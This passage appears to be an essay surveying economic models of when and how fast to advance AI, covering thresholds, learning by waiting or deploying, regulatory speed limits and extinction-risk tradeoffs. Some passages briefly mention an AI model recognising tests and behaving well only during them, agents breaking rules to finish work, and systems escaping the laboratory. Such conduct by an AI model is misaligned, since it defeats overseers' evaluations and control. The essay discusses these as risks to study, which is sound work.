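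The town can raise the inflow in steps as large as 0.1 without tipping the lake, because if there is no smell at the present inflow, the next 0.1 must be safe. It then stops 0.05 short of the threshold on average, which raises the expected value to 0.45. Steps of 0.2 can cross the threshold before any smell appears, and the best plan that uses them has an expected value of only 0.30. The safe speed therefore depends on how far before the threshold the warning signal begins.

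It also depends on how far the town can trust the absence of a smell. Suppose one lake in five never smells, however close it is to tipping, and the town can't tell which kind it has. With very small steps, the best plan is now worth about 0.35. The town should stop at about 0.77 even if it has smelled nothing, because by then it has too much to lose if its lake is one that never smells.

A cap on the speed of AI development therefore doesn't reduce the risk by itself if survival is the only evidence. People reach the same level later, with the same chance of disaster.

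Diekert shows that a delay between the crossing and the disaster is not by itself a reason to go slowly. If people find out that they have crossed only when disaster strikes, dividing the increase still gains them nothing. The delay makes experiments more attractive, because it postpones the loss. It favours caution only when people can do something useful before the disaster arrives.

### Crossings that nobody notices

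Liski and Salanié picture a skater on thin ice. She enjoys going further from the shore, but the ice gets thinner as she goes. After the first crack, she can still turn back while the ice holds. How badly she is hurt when it breaks depends on how far she still is from the shore. In their model, however, the planner gets no such warning and finds out that the threshold has been passed only when the catastrophe happens, perhaps many years later.

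She therefore has to consider what Liski and Salanié call the legacy of the past: the probability that earlier increases have already triggered a catastrophe that hasn't yet happened. Let M be the highest level reached so far, and F(M) the prior probability that the threshold lies below it. Let C be the probability, judged at the outset, that people would have crossed the threshold by now but that the disaster would still be on its way. The legacy, π, is then

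π = C / (1 − F(M) + C)

Suppose the town has raised its inflow to 0.5, and a lake that has passed its threshold takes ten years on average to turn murky, with the same chance each year. If the town made the whole increase today, the legacy is 50%. If the lake stays clear at 0.5, the legacy falls to about 27% after ten years and about 5% after thirty.

The legacy also depends on how quickly the town reached 0.5. If it rose steadily over the past fifty years, the legacy today is about 17%. If it made the same rise in the past year, the legacy is about 49%, and the town has far more reason to worry even though its inflow and clean record are the same.

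What the planner should do about this worry depends on whether backing away would reduce the damage. Liski and Salanié compare two levels. Q_E is where she would stop advancing if she knew that she hadn't yet triggered anything. Q_D is the level she would aim for if she knew that a catastrophe was on its way. They satisfy

φ(Q_E) = k·h(Q_E)·D(Q_E)

φ(Q_D) = k·D′(Q_D)

Here φ(Q) is the lasting gain from a slightly higher level, D(Q) is the damage if the catastrophe strikes at level Q, and D′(Q) is the rate at which that damage grows as the level rises. The hazard rate h(Q) is the chance, per unit of increase, that the next small step crosses the threshold, given that the threshold is above Q. The factor k = λ/(λ + ρ) discounts the damage because it comes later, where λ is the yearly rate at which a pending catastrophe strikes and ρ is the discount rate.

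If the damage is much the same at every level, Q_D is above Q_E. Retreating would achieve little, so a planner who starts low keeps advancing and stops somewhere between the two, where

φ(Q) = k·[(1 − π)·h(Q)·D(Q) + π·D′(Q)]

The higher the legacy when the planner stops, the closer she is to Q_D. If the catastrophe is probably coming anyway, she may as well enjoy the benefits available until it arrives. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. In their example of a carbon budget, a planner whose legacy is above a critical level never stops emitting and is certain to trigger the catastrophe.

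If the damage rises steeply with the level, Q_D is below Q_E, and a high legacy makes her more careful. She lowers the level so that a pending catastrophe would do less harm, and waits. As years pass without a catastrophe, the legacy fades and she returns to her earlier level. If that level was below Q_E, she goes past it, experimenting again, and eventually settles at Q_E. She can therefore stop experimenting and later resume without any change in her values or any new test, because she has become more confident that the earlier increases were harmless.

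One simulation applies this to a pandemic in which the health system may break down. The number of infected people starts at 230. If there is any chance that a breakdown is already on its way, the best policy begins with a complete lockdown, and a higher legacy means a longer lockdown. The planner then gradually relaxes it until infections are back at 230.

Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden was lenient during Covid-19 while Finland and Norway acted strictly and early. They point to Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, who thought that nobody could contain the virus and that a strict lockdown would delay the harm without preventing it. This explanation fits the model, but the comparison can't rule out that the countries weighed deaths against economic activity differently. A high legacy also isn't enough to justify leniency.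 If a lockdown would have made the breakdown less deadly, the same belief would have justified stricter measures.

The same applies to the claim that it is too late to slow down AI. Having already crossed the threshold would be a reason to carry on only if slowing down did little to limit the damage. Suppose the systems that companies use to build later ones contain a fault that nobody has noticed. The harm would probably be smaller if those systems were fewer and had less authority when the fault became apparent, which is a reason to pull back. Pulling back would help much less with a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

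### What survival shows after a fast rise

Guillouet and Martimort study a decision-maker whose activity adds to a stock that never shrinks. Once the stock passes an unknown threshold, the chance of a catastrophe in any short period jumps from zero to a fixed level, and nothing she does afterwards changes it. She never observes the crossing. The catastrophe ends all further benefits.

They find three effects on how fast she should go. The irreversibility effect slows her down because everything she adds brings her permanently closer to a threshold that may still lie ahead. The pseudo-learning effect slows her further because each quiet period makes it more likely that she hasn't crossed the threshold and still has something to protect. She therefore becomes more careful after a quiet period, whereas people often treat a clean record as permission to speed up.

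The third effect, which they call the end-of-support effect, makes her speed up. It arises if she is sure the threshold can't lie above some upper limit. As she nears that limit, she becomes almost certain she has already passed the threshold, so restraint protects very little.

In their numerical example, someone who cared only about the present would add 2 units per period. A decision-maker who knows that the threshold is at 10 starts at 0.59 and slows down as she approaches it. If she instead thinks there is a 90% chance that she passed the threshold before she began, and a 10% chance that it is at 10, she starts at 1.85, since she probably has little left to protect. After about five quiet periods, the probability that she has already crossed it falls to about 6%. From then on she adds less per period than if she had known from the start that the threshold was at 10, partly because she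 has already used up more of the distance.

The end-of-support effect is tiny in this example, changing her last step before the limit by about one part in 200,000. It is much stronger when the threshold could be anywhere in a continuous range, where she acts as if only the present mattered by the time she reaches the upper limit. The effect probably deserves little weight for AI, because nobody can name a level that the threshold can't exceed. It would also vanish if she noticed the crossing at once, so she would still hold back strongly just before the limit.

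Guillouet and Martimort also explain why she learns so little from survival after a fast rise. If the stock reached its present level long ago, crossing the threshold would probably have caused a catastrophe by now, so survival is good evidence that she didn't cross it. If most of the increase is recent, a catastrophe has had little time to happen even if she crossed the threshold, so her beliefs should stay close to the prior.

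This matters if Amodei is right that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that its advances over the past six months crossed a threshold, and that the resulting disaster would take two years on average to appear. Six months without a disaster would lower the probability only to about 9%. Two more years without a disaster or any further advance would lower it to about 3.5%. If the laboratory instead kept advancing rapidly for those two years without a disaster, it would also become more confident about the first six months, but it would have added newer, less tested advances.

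### Whether learning justifies more risk

A successful step gives people the benefit of a higher level now and the knowledge that they can keep using it. In *Managing ecological systems with unknown threshold locations*, Rogers (2013) simulates a manager who decides how much fertiliser to allow near a lake, to see how much difference this knowledge makes. One version of the manager takes into account what she may learn, while the other ignores it in the first period. If the lake can recover, the manager who takes learning into account allows more fertiliser and accepts a greater risk of tipping the lake.

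Rogers concludes that counting the value of learning generally justifies more risk, whatever the prior or the type of ecosystem. His results for a lake that can't recover are more mixed. When the threshold lies somewhere between 0.51 and 1.26, the manager who counts learning and the manager who ignores it both stop just short of 0.51 and take no risk. If the lower limit is 0.26 instead, the manager who ignores learning still takes no risk, while the one who counts it accepts a 5% risk of tipping the lake when the upper limit is 1.01, 13% when it is 1.51 and 21% when it is 2.01.

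Raising the upper limit increases the manager's uncertainty, but it also moves the threshold further away on average and makes each unit of fertiliser less likely to reach it. The manager is therefore responding partly to a more optimistic prior, so these figures do not by themselves show that greater ignorance justifies greater risk.

The uniform threshold example shows more clearly when learning justifies risking an irreversible loss. Suppose a tenth of the value of any inflow comes in the first year and the rest comes later, and that, as before, a tipped lake is worth 0. A town that ignores learning assumes it will return to its old safe level, s, after one year at a higher inflow. It takes a risk only if s is below about 0.09. A town that accounts for learning knows it can keep the higher inflow for good if the lake doesn't tip, so it takes a risk whenever s is below 0.5. From a safe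 level of 0.2, it should go to 0.5, at a 37.5% risk of losing the lake. If s is above 0.5, neither town should take any risk.

A worse disaster shrinks this range quickly. If tipping the lake leaves the town with −K instead of 0, an increase is worthwhile only when s is below (1 − K)/2. With K at 0.5, the town should stop taking risks once s reaches 0.25. With K at 1 or more, the disaster is at least as bad as the best possible outcome is good, and no increase is worthwhile even from a level of 0, whether or not the town counts the value of learning.

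The laboratory in the earlier example stood to gain 1 and lose 20, which is far beyond that point. It could still justify a step if it thought there was probably no threshold within reach. If m is the probability that a threshold lies between 0 and 1, again with every location equally likely, a step from 0 is worth taking only when m × K is below 1. With K at 20, m has to be below 5%. A laboratory that starts at 10% could get close to 5% by advancing halfway and surviving, but by then it would already have taken half the risk.

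## Learning by waiting, by testing and by deploying

A laboratory that can learn only by advancing has to take a risk to find out how large the risk is. Waiting is much more attractive when evidence can also arrive with time or from tests that expose nobody to the danger. Economists have given nearly opposite advice on AI largely because they disagree about where the evidence will come from.

### When time alone brings evidence

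Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. There is a probability μ that the new technology will turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random date, at a rate of λ a year, however many sectors use the technology. While none arrives, Bayes's rule lowers the probability:

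dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, so λ is 0.05. Twenty years without a disaster lower μ to about 8%, and forty lower it to about 3%.

A sector should adopt the new technology once the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the chance that a disaster arrives this year (μλ), times the chance that the sector can't switch back afterwards, times the discounted value of what the sector would then lose. In the example, half of the sectors can't switch back, and the yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The sectors that would lose the least adopt first, and the others follow as society becomes more confident.

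Suppose output grows by 2% a year with the old technology and 2.6% with the new one, and society discounts the future at 4%. Full adoption across all sectors should then take about 40 years. If output instead grows by 3.8% a year with the new technology, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology. A sector that can't escape net damage that starts at one unit a year loses about 71 units in present value if the damage grows at 2.6% a year, and 500 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth also brings larger benefits, but most of them come far in the future, so delaying adoption by a year gives up little of their total value.

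This doesn't hold at every date. On the same figures, the faster technology should enter its first sectors after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one, because its advantage in output builds up sooner. Its adoption falls behind after about 22 years, and by year 40 it should be in 30% of sectors, compared with 78% for the slower one. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth favours faster adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output.

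However, passive waiting does little to justify a short pause. In this example, six uneventful months lower the probability of disaster only from 20% to 19.6%. The value of the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter called for would have had to come from what people did during it.

The model also depends heavily on the assumption that people learn at the same rate whether or not they adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that early adoption might also teach people something, or increase the risk.

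### When only use brings evidence

Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a draft of an article that appeared in 2025. His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b per unit of adoption and, if it is harmful, does damage d, which is larger than b. The chance that society discovers the harm in the first period equals the share of people who adopt AI, so it is zero if nobody does.

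Suppose first that society can withdraw AI after one period. Full adoption then has an expected value of b − μd in the first period. In the second, society keeps AI if it has proved safe, which has probability 1 − μ, and otherwise withdraws it. With a discount factor δ for the second period, full adoption is worthwhile when

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

Collecting the terms in μ gives

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

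With b at 1, d at 5 and δ at 0.9, the limit is 0.32. Without learning, it would be b/d, or 0.20. (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would make the limit 0.46, but the plus sign follows from his inequality.) At a prior of 30%, society loses 0.5 on average in the first period and gains 0.63 in the second, so it accepts the early loss in order to learn.

A longer future strengthens this argument. If society could keep using safe AI indefinitely, with the same discount factor each period, the limit would rise to about 0.71.

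But early release is best at a 30% prior only because society has no other way to learn. Suppose a laboratory test took one period and caught 80% of harmful systems. Waiting for the test would be worth 0.41, compared with 0.13 for releasing AI at once, and waiting would remain the better choice as long as the test caught more than about 54% of harmful systems. At a 10% prior, releasing AI at once is worth 1.31, and even a perfect test would not make up for the lost period.

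Some harms are hard to find in a laboratory because they depend on how people respond. Gans gives the example of generative AI in schools, which could discourage students by making assessment harder but could also give them new ways to learn. A social media algorithm may seem harmless at first but change behaviour once many people use it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, also lists misinformation and job losses as possible harms. It concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it or are very worried to begin with.

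### What irreversibility changes

If society can't withdraw AI, it still learns whether AI is harmful but can't act on what it learns, so any damage continues in the second period. The expected value of full adoption is then (1 + δ)(b − μd), and the limit falls back to exactly 0.20.

A partial release can still help, because Gans assumes that releasing AI to half the population does half the damage. With the same numbers, full adoption in the first period is best only up to a prior of about 12%. At 20%, the best first release covers half the population, and above about 23% society should not start. Learning therefore makes optimists more careful and leads a few mild pessimists to accept a limited release they would otherwise have refused.

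In Gans's model, a release to 5% of people has only a 5% chance of exposing the harm, but researchers who watched those people closely might be far more likely to detect it. The table compares a closely watched trial of this size with the other choices, again with b at 1, d at 5 and δ at 0.9. The test and the trial each catch 80% of harmful systems.

| Choice in the first period | Prior 10% | Prior 20% | Prior 30% |
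|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone, withdrawal possible | 1.31 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Release to everyone, withdrawal impossible | 0.95 | 0.00 | −0.95 |
| Wait for a laboratory test | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Trial on 5% of people, withdrawal impossible | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The trial does almost as well as the laboratory test, and it might catch harms that the test can't. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a similar policy, in which the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited experiment. If it chooses the experiment, it uses the results to decide between public release and withdrawal. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also prefers small-scale experiments to a pause, as long as people can still limit the damage.

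### When the first sign of harm is the catastrophe

The case for early release depends on people being able to survive the first harm and respond to it. That is a reasonable assumption for the job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks that mainly concern Gans. It fails if the first sign of harm is the catastrophe itself, because withdrawing AI would then come too late. A company might be able to switch off a model within an hour, but that would do nothing about a pathogen somebody had already made with it.

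A small release is not much safer in such cases. Releasing a model to 1% of users may carry far more than 1% of the danger of a full release if one user could start a pandemic with it or one copy could spread by itself. If nothing goes wrong, the release provides only affirmative learning.

The case for early release therefore depends on how often a dangerous system would cause a smaller accident first. Suppose some dangerous systems do damage of 5 and are then withdrawn, while the others immediately cause a net loss of 200. If the prior probability of danger is 10%, release is worthwhile only if more than about 93% of dangerous systems would cause the smaller accident first. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was a warning of this kind, but nobody can estimate that percentage from one incident.

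### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Evidence about AI probably comes from both waiting and scaling up. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. It may learn something whenever it raises the level and whenever time passes. Some evidence requires both, because a side effect may appear only after the technology has spent long enough at a high level.

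The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it has more to gain from success or less to lose from failure than society does. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly how much risk it wants to take. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose that the regulator work out the path she would choose if she controlled the technology and had only her own information. That path sets a ceiling for each period. The firm can scale up to the ceiling without paying tax, but can't exceed it. They call this an adaptive speed limit because the ceiling moves as the regulator learns more.

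Their first theorem is that no other tax or rule in the model gives society a better guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn and the preferences it might have. If the firm wants to go faster than the ceiling, the rule holds it to the path the regulator would have chosen. If a firm that likes risk more than society does chooses to go more slowly, it has found a reason for caution, and society benefits from that caution too.

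The second theorem concerns time-consistency. A rule is time-consistent if, at every point, the regulator has no other rule available that would do at least as well in every case and better in some. A rule can fail this test if the firm can change its pace to influence later policy, if new evidence removes the reason for the rule, or if the regulator loses the incentive to enforce it once the technology has reached a higher level. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee. Time-consistency is useful for AI because a company that expects the government to give way has little reason to prepare for a limit.

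The earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a firm that learns only by developing the technology. The best rule in that model charges the firm a flat fee and lets it experiment freely up to a hard quota. The quota protects society when the firm grows more optimistic, but not enough to justify continuing from the regulator's point of view. Suppose the firm will stop only if it puts the chance of harm above 30%, while the regulator would stop at anything above 10%. If months without a disaster slowly lower the firm's estimate from 29% to 15%, the firm will continue the whole way, although a regulator with the same beliefs would have stopped at the start. A tax that rises steadily with development can fail very badly here, because the firm may stay just optimistic enough to keep paying it.

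The quota stays fixed unless the regulator also learns. If she does, she can adjust it, but she can't undo what the firm has already built. The 2026 speed limit adds the passage of time, so a period at the same level can also give her a reason to raise the ceiling.

These results rest on assumptions that only partly fit AI. In the model, the technology is either good, so that more of it is always better, or bad, so that more of it is always worse. The regulator therefore learns whether the technology is dangerous, not where a threshold lies. There is only one firm, so nobody can overtake it while it waits, and the regulator can see how far the firm has gone and enforce the ceiling. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them.

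The guarantee also depends on how good the regulator's information is. If she learns nothing, she has no reason to raise the ceiling, and if she is overconfident, she will set it too high. This supports Amodei's proposal to put external evaluators inside the companies.

In hindsight, Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 letter premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. The second reason is stronger, since a lack of harm soon after a fast rise in capability is weak evidence of safety.

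### Learning about the danger and reducing it

Besides learning how dangerous a technology is, people can use a delay to make it safer. A town that waits a year before approving a farm could survey the lake, which would help it decide but leave the danger unchanged. It could also dredge nutrients from the lake bed, which would reduce the danger even if nobody measured it. Or it could do neither because it spends the year arguing about who should pay.

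Testing and safety work can reinforce each other during a delay. The laboratory in the earlier example had a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, and stopping to test was worth about 0.23. If it used the delay to halve that chance to 5% but had no test, it would still have to stay put, so the safety work would be worth nothing. If it did the safety work and the test in the same time, the delay would be worth about 0.36.

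Safety work can also make learning less valuable. In Gans's model, with a prior of 10%, learning from deployment that AI is harmful and withdrawing it saves 0.36 on average in the second period. If better safeguards cut the damage from 5 to 3, the saving falls to 0.18. Gans concludes that reducing harm and deploying quickly to learn are partial substitutes. But when the evidence comes from a laboratory and adoption is irreversible, safeguards reduce the need to wait for it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend their model to a bad technology that may become good over time, though more slowly at a larger scale. The speed limit remains the best rule in that case.

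Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies how a laboratory could reduce a danger whose size it already knows. (Li Gan and Joshua Gans are different economists.) The laboratory divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from an automated coder to an AI that outperforms top human experts. The monthly risk of losing control is

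[h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

Here F is the level of capability, h(F) is the monthly risk of having a model at that level, and k(F) is the risk of each further step, however long the step takes. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of risk. At the rate Gan assumes, a month of safety research lowers all later risk by about 8%.

Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level, but it also means spending more months at each level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also considers this tradeoff in asking when to pause. On Gan's baseline figures, the extra time for safety research matters more, so slowing down lowers the risk. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would by itself raise the risk.

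Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He then sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance to 40%. Because he assumed this effect, his model can't show that a pause would work that well. It is more useful for comparing a pause with other ways of improving safety.

The laboratory could instead take computing power for safety from customers and none from capability research, which would avoid delaying new capabilities. If it does this mostly at the beginning, when safety knowledge has the longest time to help, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. The laboratory would start with more than a third of its computing power on safety, and customers would lose the equivalent of about two months of service. If the chance at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, the same approach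 reduces it to 14%.

Cutting research may also delay progress less than people expect. In Gan's baseline, a laboratory that halves the share of its computing power used for capability research finishes only about four months later, because the total supply of computing power keeps growing and halving the amount used for research slows research by less than half. A government that wants a particular speed limit would therefore have to check how fast capabilities are rising as well as how much computing power goes into research.

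### What present models can teach

Safety research on present models is less valuable if its results don't apply to stronger ones. Gan's baseline assumes that they apply fully, but he also tries cases in which they lose value as models improve. That loss barely affects how the laboratory should divide its computing power. If safety work doesn't also speed up capabilities, a fixed division chosen in ignorance comes within 0.28 percentage points of the best one he tested. If it does, the gap grows to between 7 and 11 points.

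That is reassuring only about how to divide the computing power. Gan's regulator has to let the laboratory finish developing the technology and can delay it by at most 12 months. If she could stop it altogether, knowing whether safety research carries over to stronger models might be worth far more.

Researchers can study some dangers directly on current models. They can test whether a model helps a beginner with a dangerous biological task, whether an agent breaks rules to finish its work, and whether safeguards withstand an attack. The results apply to the model tested, under similar conditions. Researchers can also use current models to study effects on jobs, schools and public debate, but mostly by watching people use the models.

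Other dangers depend on abilities that present models may not have. Researchers can't observe whether people would keep control of a system that is far better than them at deception until such a system exists. They also can't yet directly measure how fast AI would improve once it did nearly all the research. They can run substitute tests, such as training a model to hide a known fault and asking auditors to find it, but a method that works on a weaker model may fail on a stronger one.

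Later evidence can also change what earlier results mean, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows for this. If researchers found that a new model could recognise tests and behave well only during them, they would have to reconsider the clean results of its predecessors, and a long record of passed tests could suddenly lose much of its value.

Amodei was probably right that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about some of these dangers, but the same argument could justify every further advance, since the next model will usually be better to study than the current one. In Gan's model, safety work should come early relative to serving customers unless it becomes much more productive as models improve. To justify leaving it until later, its productivity would have to more than triple between the automated coder and the final system, and even that might not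 be enough.

If a danger appears only in stronger models, researchers will eventually run out of useful experiments on current ones. They might then learn more by advancing slightly and then pausing for a long time than by staying where they are. This makes sense only if the small advance is unlikely to cross the threshold, which they would have to judge mainly from the weaker models they already have.

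## What restraint costs and what it protects

A long pause gives researchers time, but it also delays whatever benefits better AI would have brought. Comparing that loss with a chance of catastrophe requires measuring both in the same units. Economists have used consumption and philosophers years of life, and the results differ widely.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by a fraction g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. The society should keep the AI running while

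δ·v(c) ≤ g

Here c is consumption per person, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If AI brings 10% growth, it is worth starting only when the yearly risk of extinction is below about 1.7%.

The value of life, v, rises as people get richer, and the society should stop the AI when v reaches g/δ, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction. If that risk is 1%, it should stop when v is 10. How long this takes depends on relative risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, the society should run the AI for 40 years, multiplying its consumption by 55 and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it should never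 start in either case.

Jones assumes no growth once the AI is off. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, allows growth of 2% a year without the AI. With γ just above 1, this shortens the best length of time to use the AI from 37 years to 15.

In a second model, Jones gives society one choice: adopt AI, with a single immediate risk of extinction, or never adopt it. If U is the total welfare that society can expect, the highest acceptable risk is

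δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest acceptable risk for different benefits from AI.

| Risk aversion, γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
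| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When risk aversion (γ) is 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, because a person's yearly utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich she becomes. Going from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, but ordinary growth would eventually bring much of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen.

Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra wealth does. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and people can weigh those extra years directly against the years they might lose. The promise of medical progress is therefore a much stronger reason to accept the risk than the promise of wealth.

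Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI extends lives. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption without lengthening lives, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too.

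That last figure depends on the choice being now or never. If society could gain the same long lives ten years later at a lower risk, later generations would lose almost nothing by waiting. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety work and that delaying until the risk is lower may be best.

Houlden adds a six-month pause to the first model, in which AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. He supposes the pause lowers the yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. In the best case it raises the value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4%.

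### How much safety is worth buying

Society can also spend money to reduce the risk without delaying anything. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

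His baseline is a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation, equal in size to the present population, raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

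Jones made up the figures for how well the spending works, so he also ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of values. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. It was zero in 33% of them, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in his baseline, the best amount would be zero.

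The same figures give a rough estimate of what restraint is worth. In his baseline, the life a typical person has left after the decade is worth about 120 years of consumption today. A slowdown that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would therefore be worth about 12% of one year's output. But this calculation leaves out the people who would die while waiting for treatments that AI might have found.

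### The standpoint of people now alive

Bostrom (2026) focuses on those people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could prevent most of these deaths. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only the interests of people who already exist.

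The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch it now or never, launching would give people longer lives on average as long as the chance that it would kill everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

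People can also wait while safety researchers lower the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, and if it starts at 5%, launching at once is best. Very slow safety progress also favours launching early, because waiting then reduces the risk very little.

These delays leave a lot of risk. Under Bostrom's formula, people launch once the risk is down to about 19% if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, or 32% if it removes a twentieth.

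The results can also change abruptly with the assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% of its level each year, people who don't discount the future should launch at once. With a discount rate of 3% a year, they should wait 29 years, because the distant centuries they might gain count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, they should again launch at once.

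Bostrom advises developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely, because he expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. In one scenario, the system already exists, and safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which roughly halves the risk. If the system would normally be five years away but people could build it sooner, he finds that they should build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

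He chose these rates himself, so they explain why a late pause does well in his model but are not evidence that it would do well in practice. He also assumes that all the danger comes at launch. If a system could cross the threshold while still in the laboratory, perhaps by escaping, people who rushed to build it would take much of the risk before their pause began.

Bostrom also adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, with faster safety progress after the first year or so, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off on average in both cases, because they launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. A measurement can therefore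 be useful even if it leads people to accept more risk on average.

Most of his tables assume that medicine won't improve much without superintelligence. If death rates instead fell to the same very low level before the launch, the best pause for a system with a 50% starting risk in the first scenario would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, the best pause would be almost 15 years.

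### Future generations

Counting future generations can reverse these conclusions. In 2003, Bostrom made the best-known argument for counting them. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a civilisation that survives could eventually contain an enormous number of people. Delaying that future by a few decades loses a tiny part of it, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His 2026 paper doesn't retract this argument, since it deliberately leaves out future generations.

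Matthew Barnett objects that the argument works for an asteroid but not necessarily for AI. An asteroid could leave nobody to build a future, whereas AI systems that replaced humanity might build a large civilisation. If they were conscious and lived well, a utilitarian who gives equal weight to all sentient beings would have no automatic reason to prefer human descendants. Barnett agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people who died, but he thinks the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species. Without that preference, he argues, the choice is between the risk to people now alive and the benefits they would lose by waiting.

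He accepts that a utilitarian could still defend delay by arguing that AI systems would not be conscious or would cause great suffering. But he thinks advocates of delay rarely argue this, and that not knowing the value of an AI civilisation is no reason to assume it would be worse than a human one.

This objection is serious, but it holds only if the two futures are very close in expected value or the AI future is better. If an AI civilisation would be worth 90% as much as a human one, the missing 10% of such a vast future would still far outweigh a few decades of delay. The objection also doesn't apply if somebody uses AI to help create a pandemic that leaves no civilisation of any kind. And people may reasonably care about humanity's future for its own sake, although they would then give up the strict impartiality of the original argument.

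### Dangers during and after a pause

A pause prolongs people's exposure to other dangers, such as war, engineered diseases and the misuse of existing AI, which better AI might help to control. If the death rate doubled once the system existed, the best pause in Bostrom's first scenario would shrink from 1.3 years to less than seven months for a starting risk of 20%. The calculation assumes this doubling and is not evidence that it would happen.

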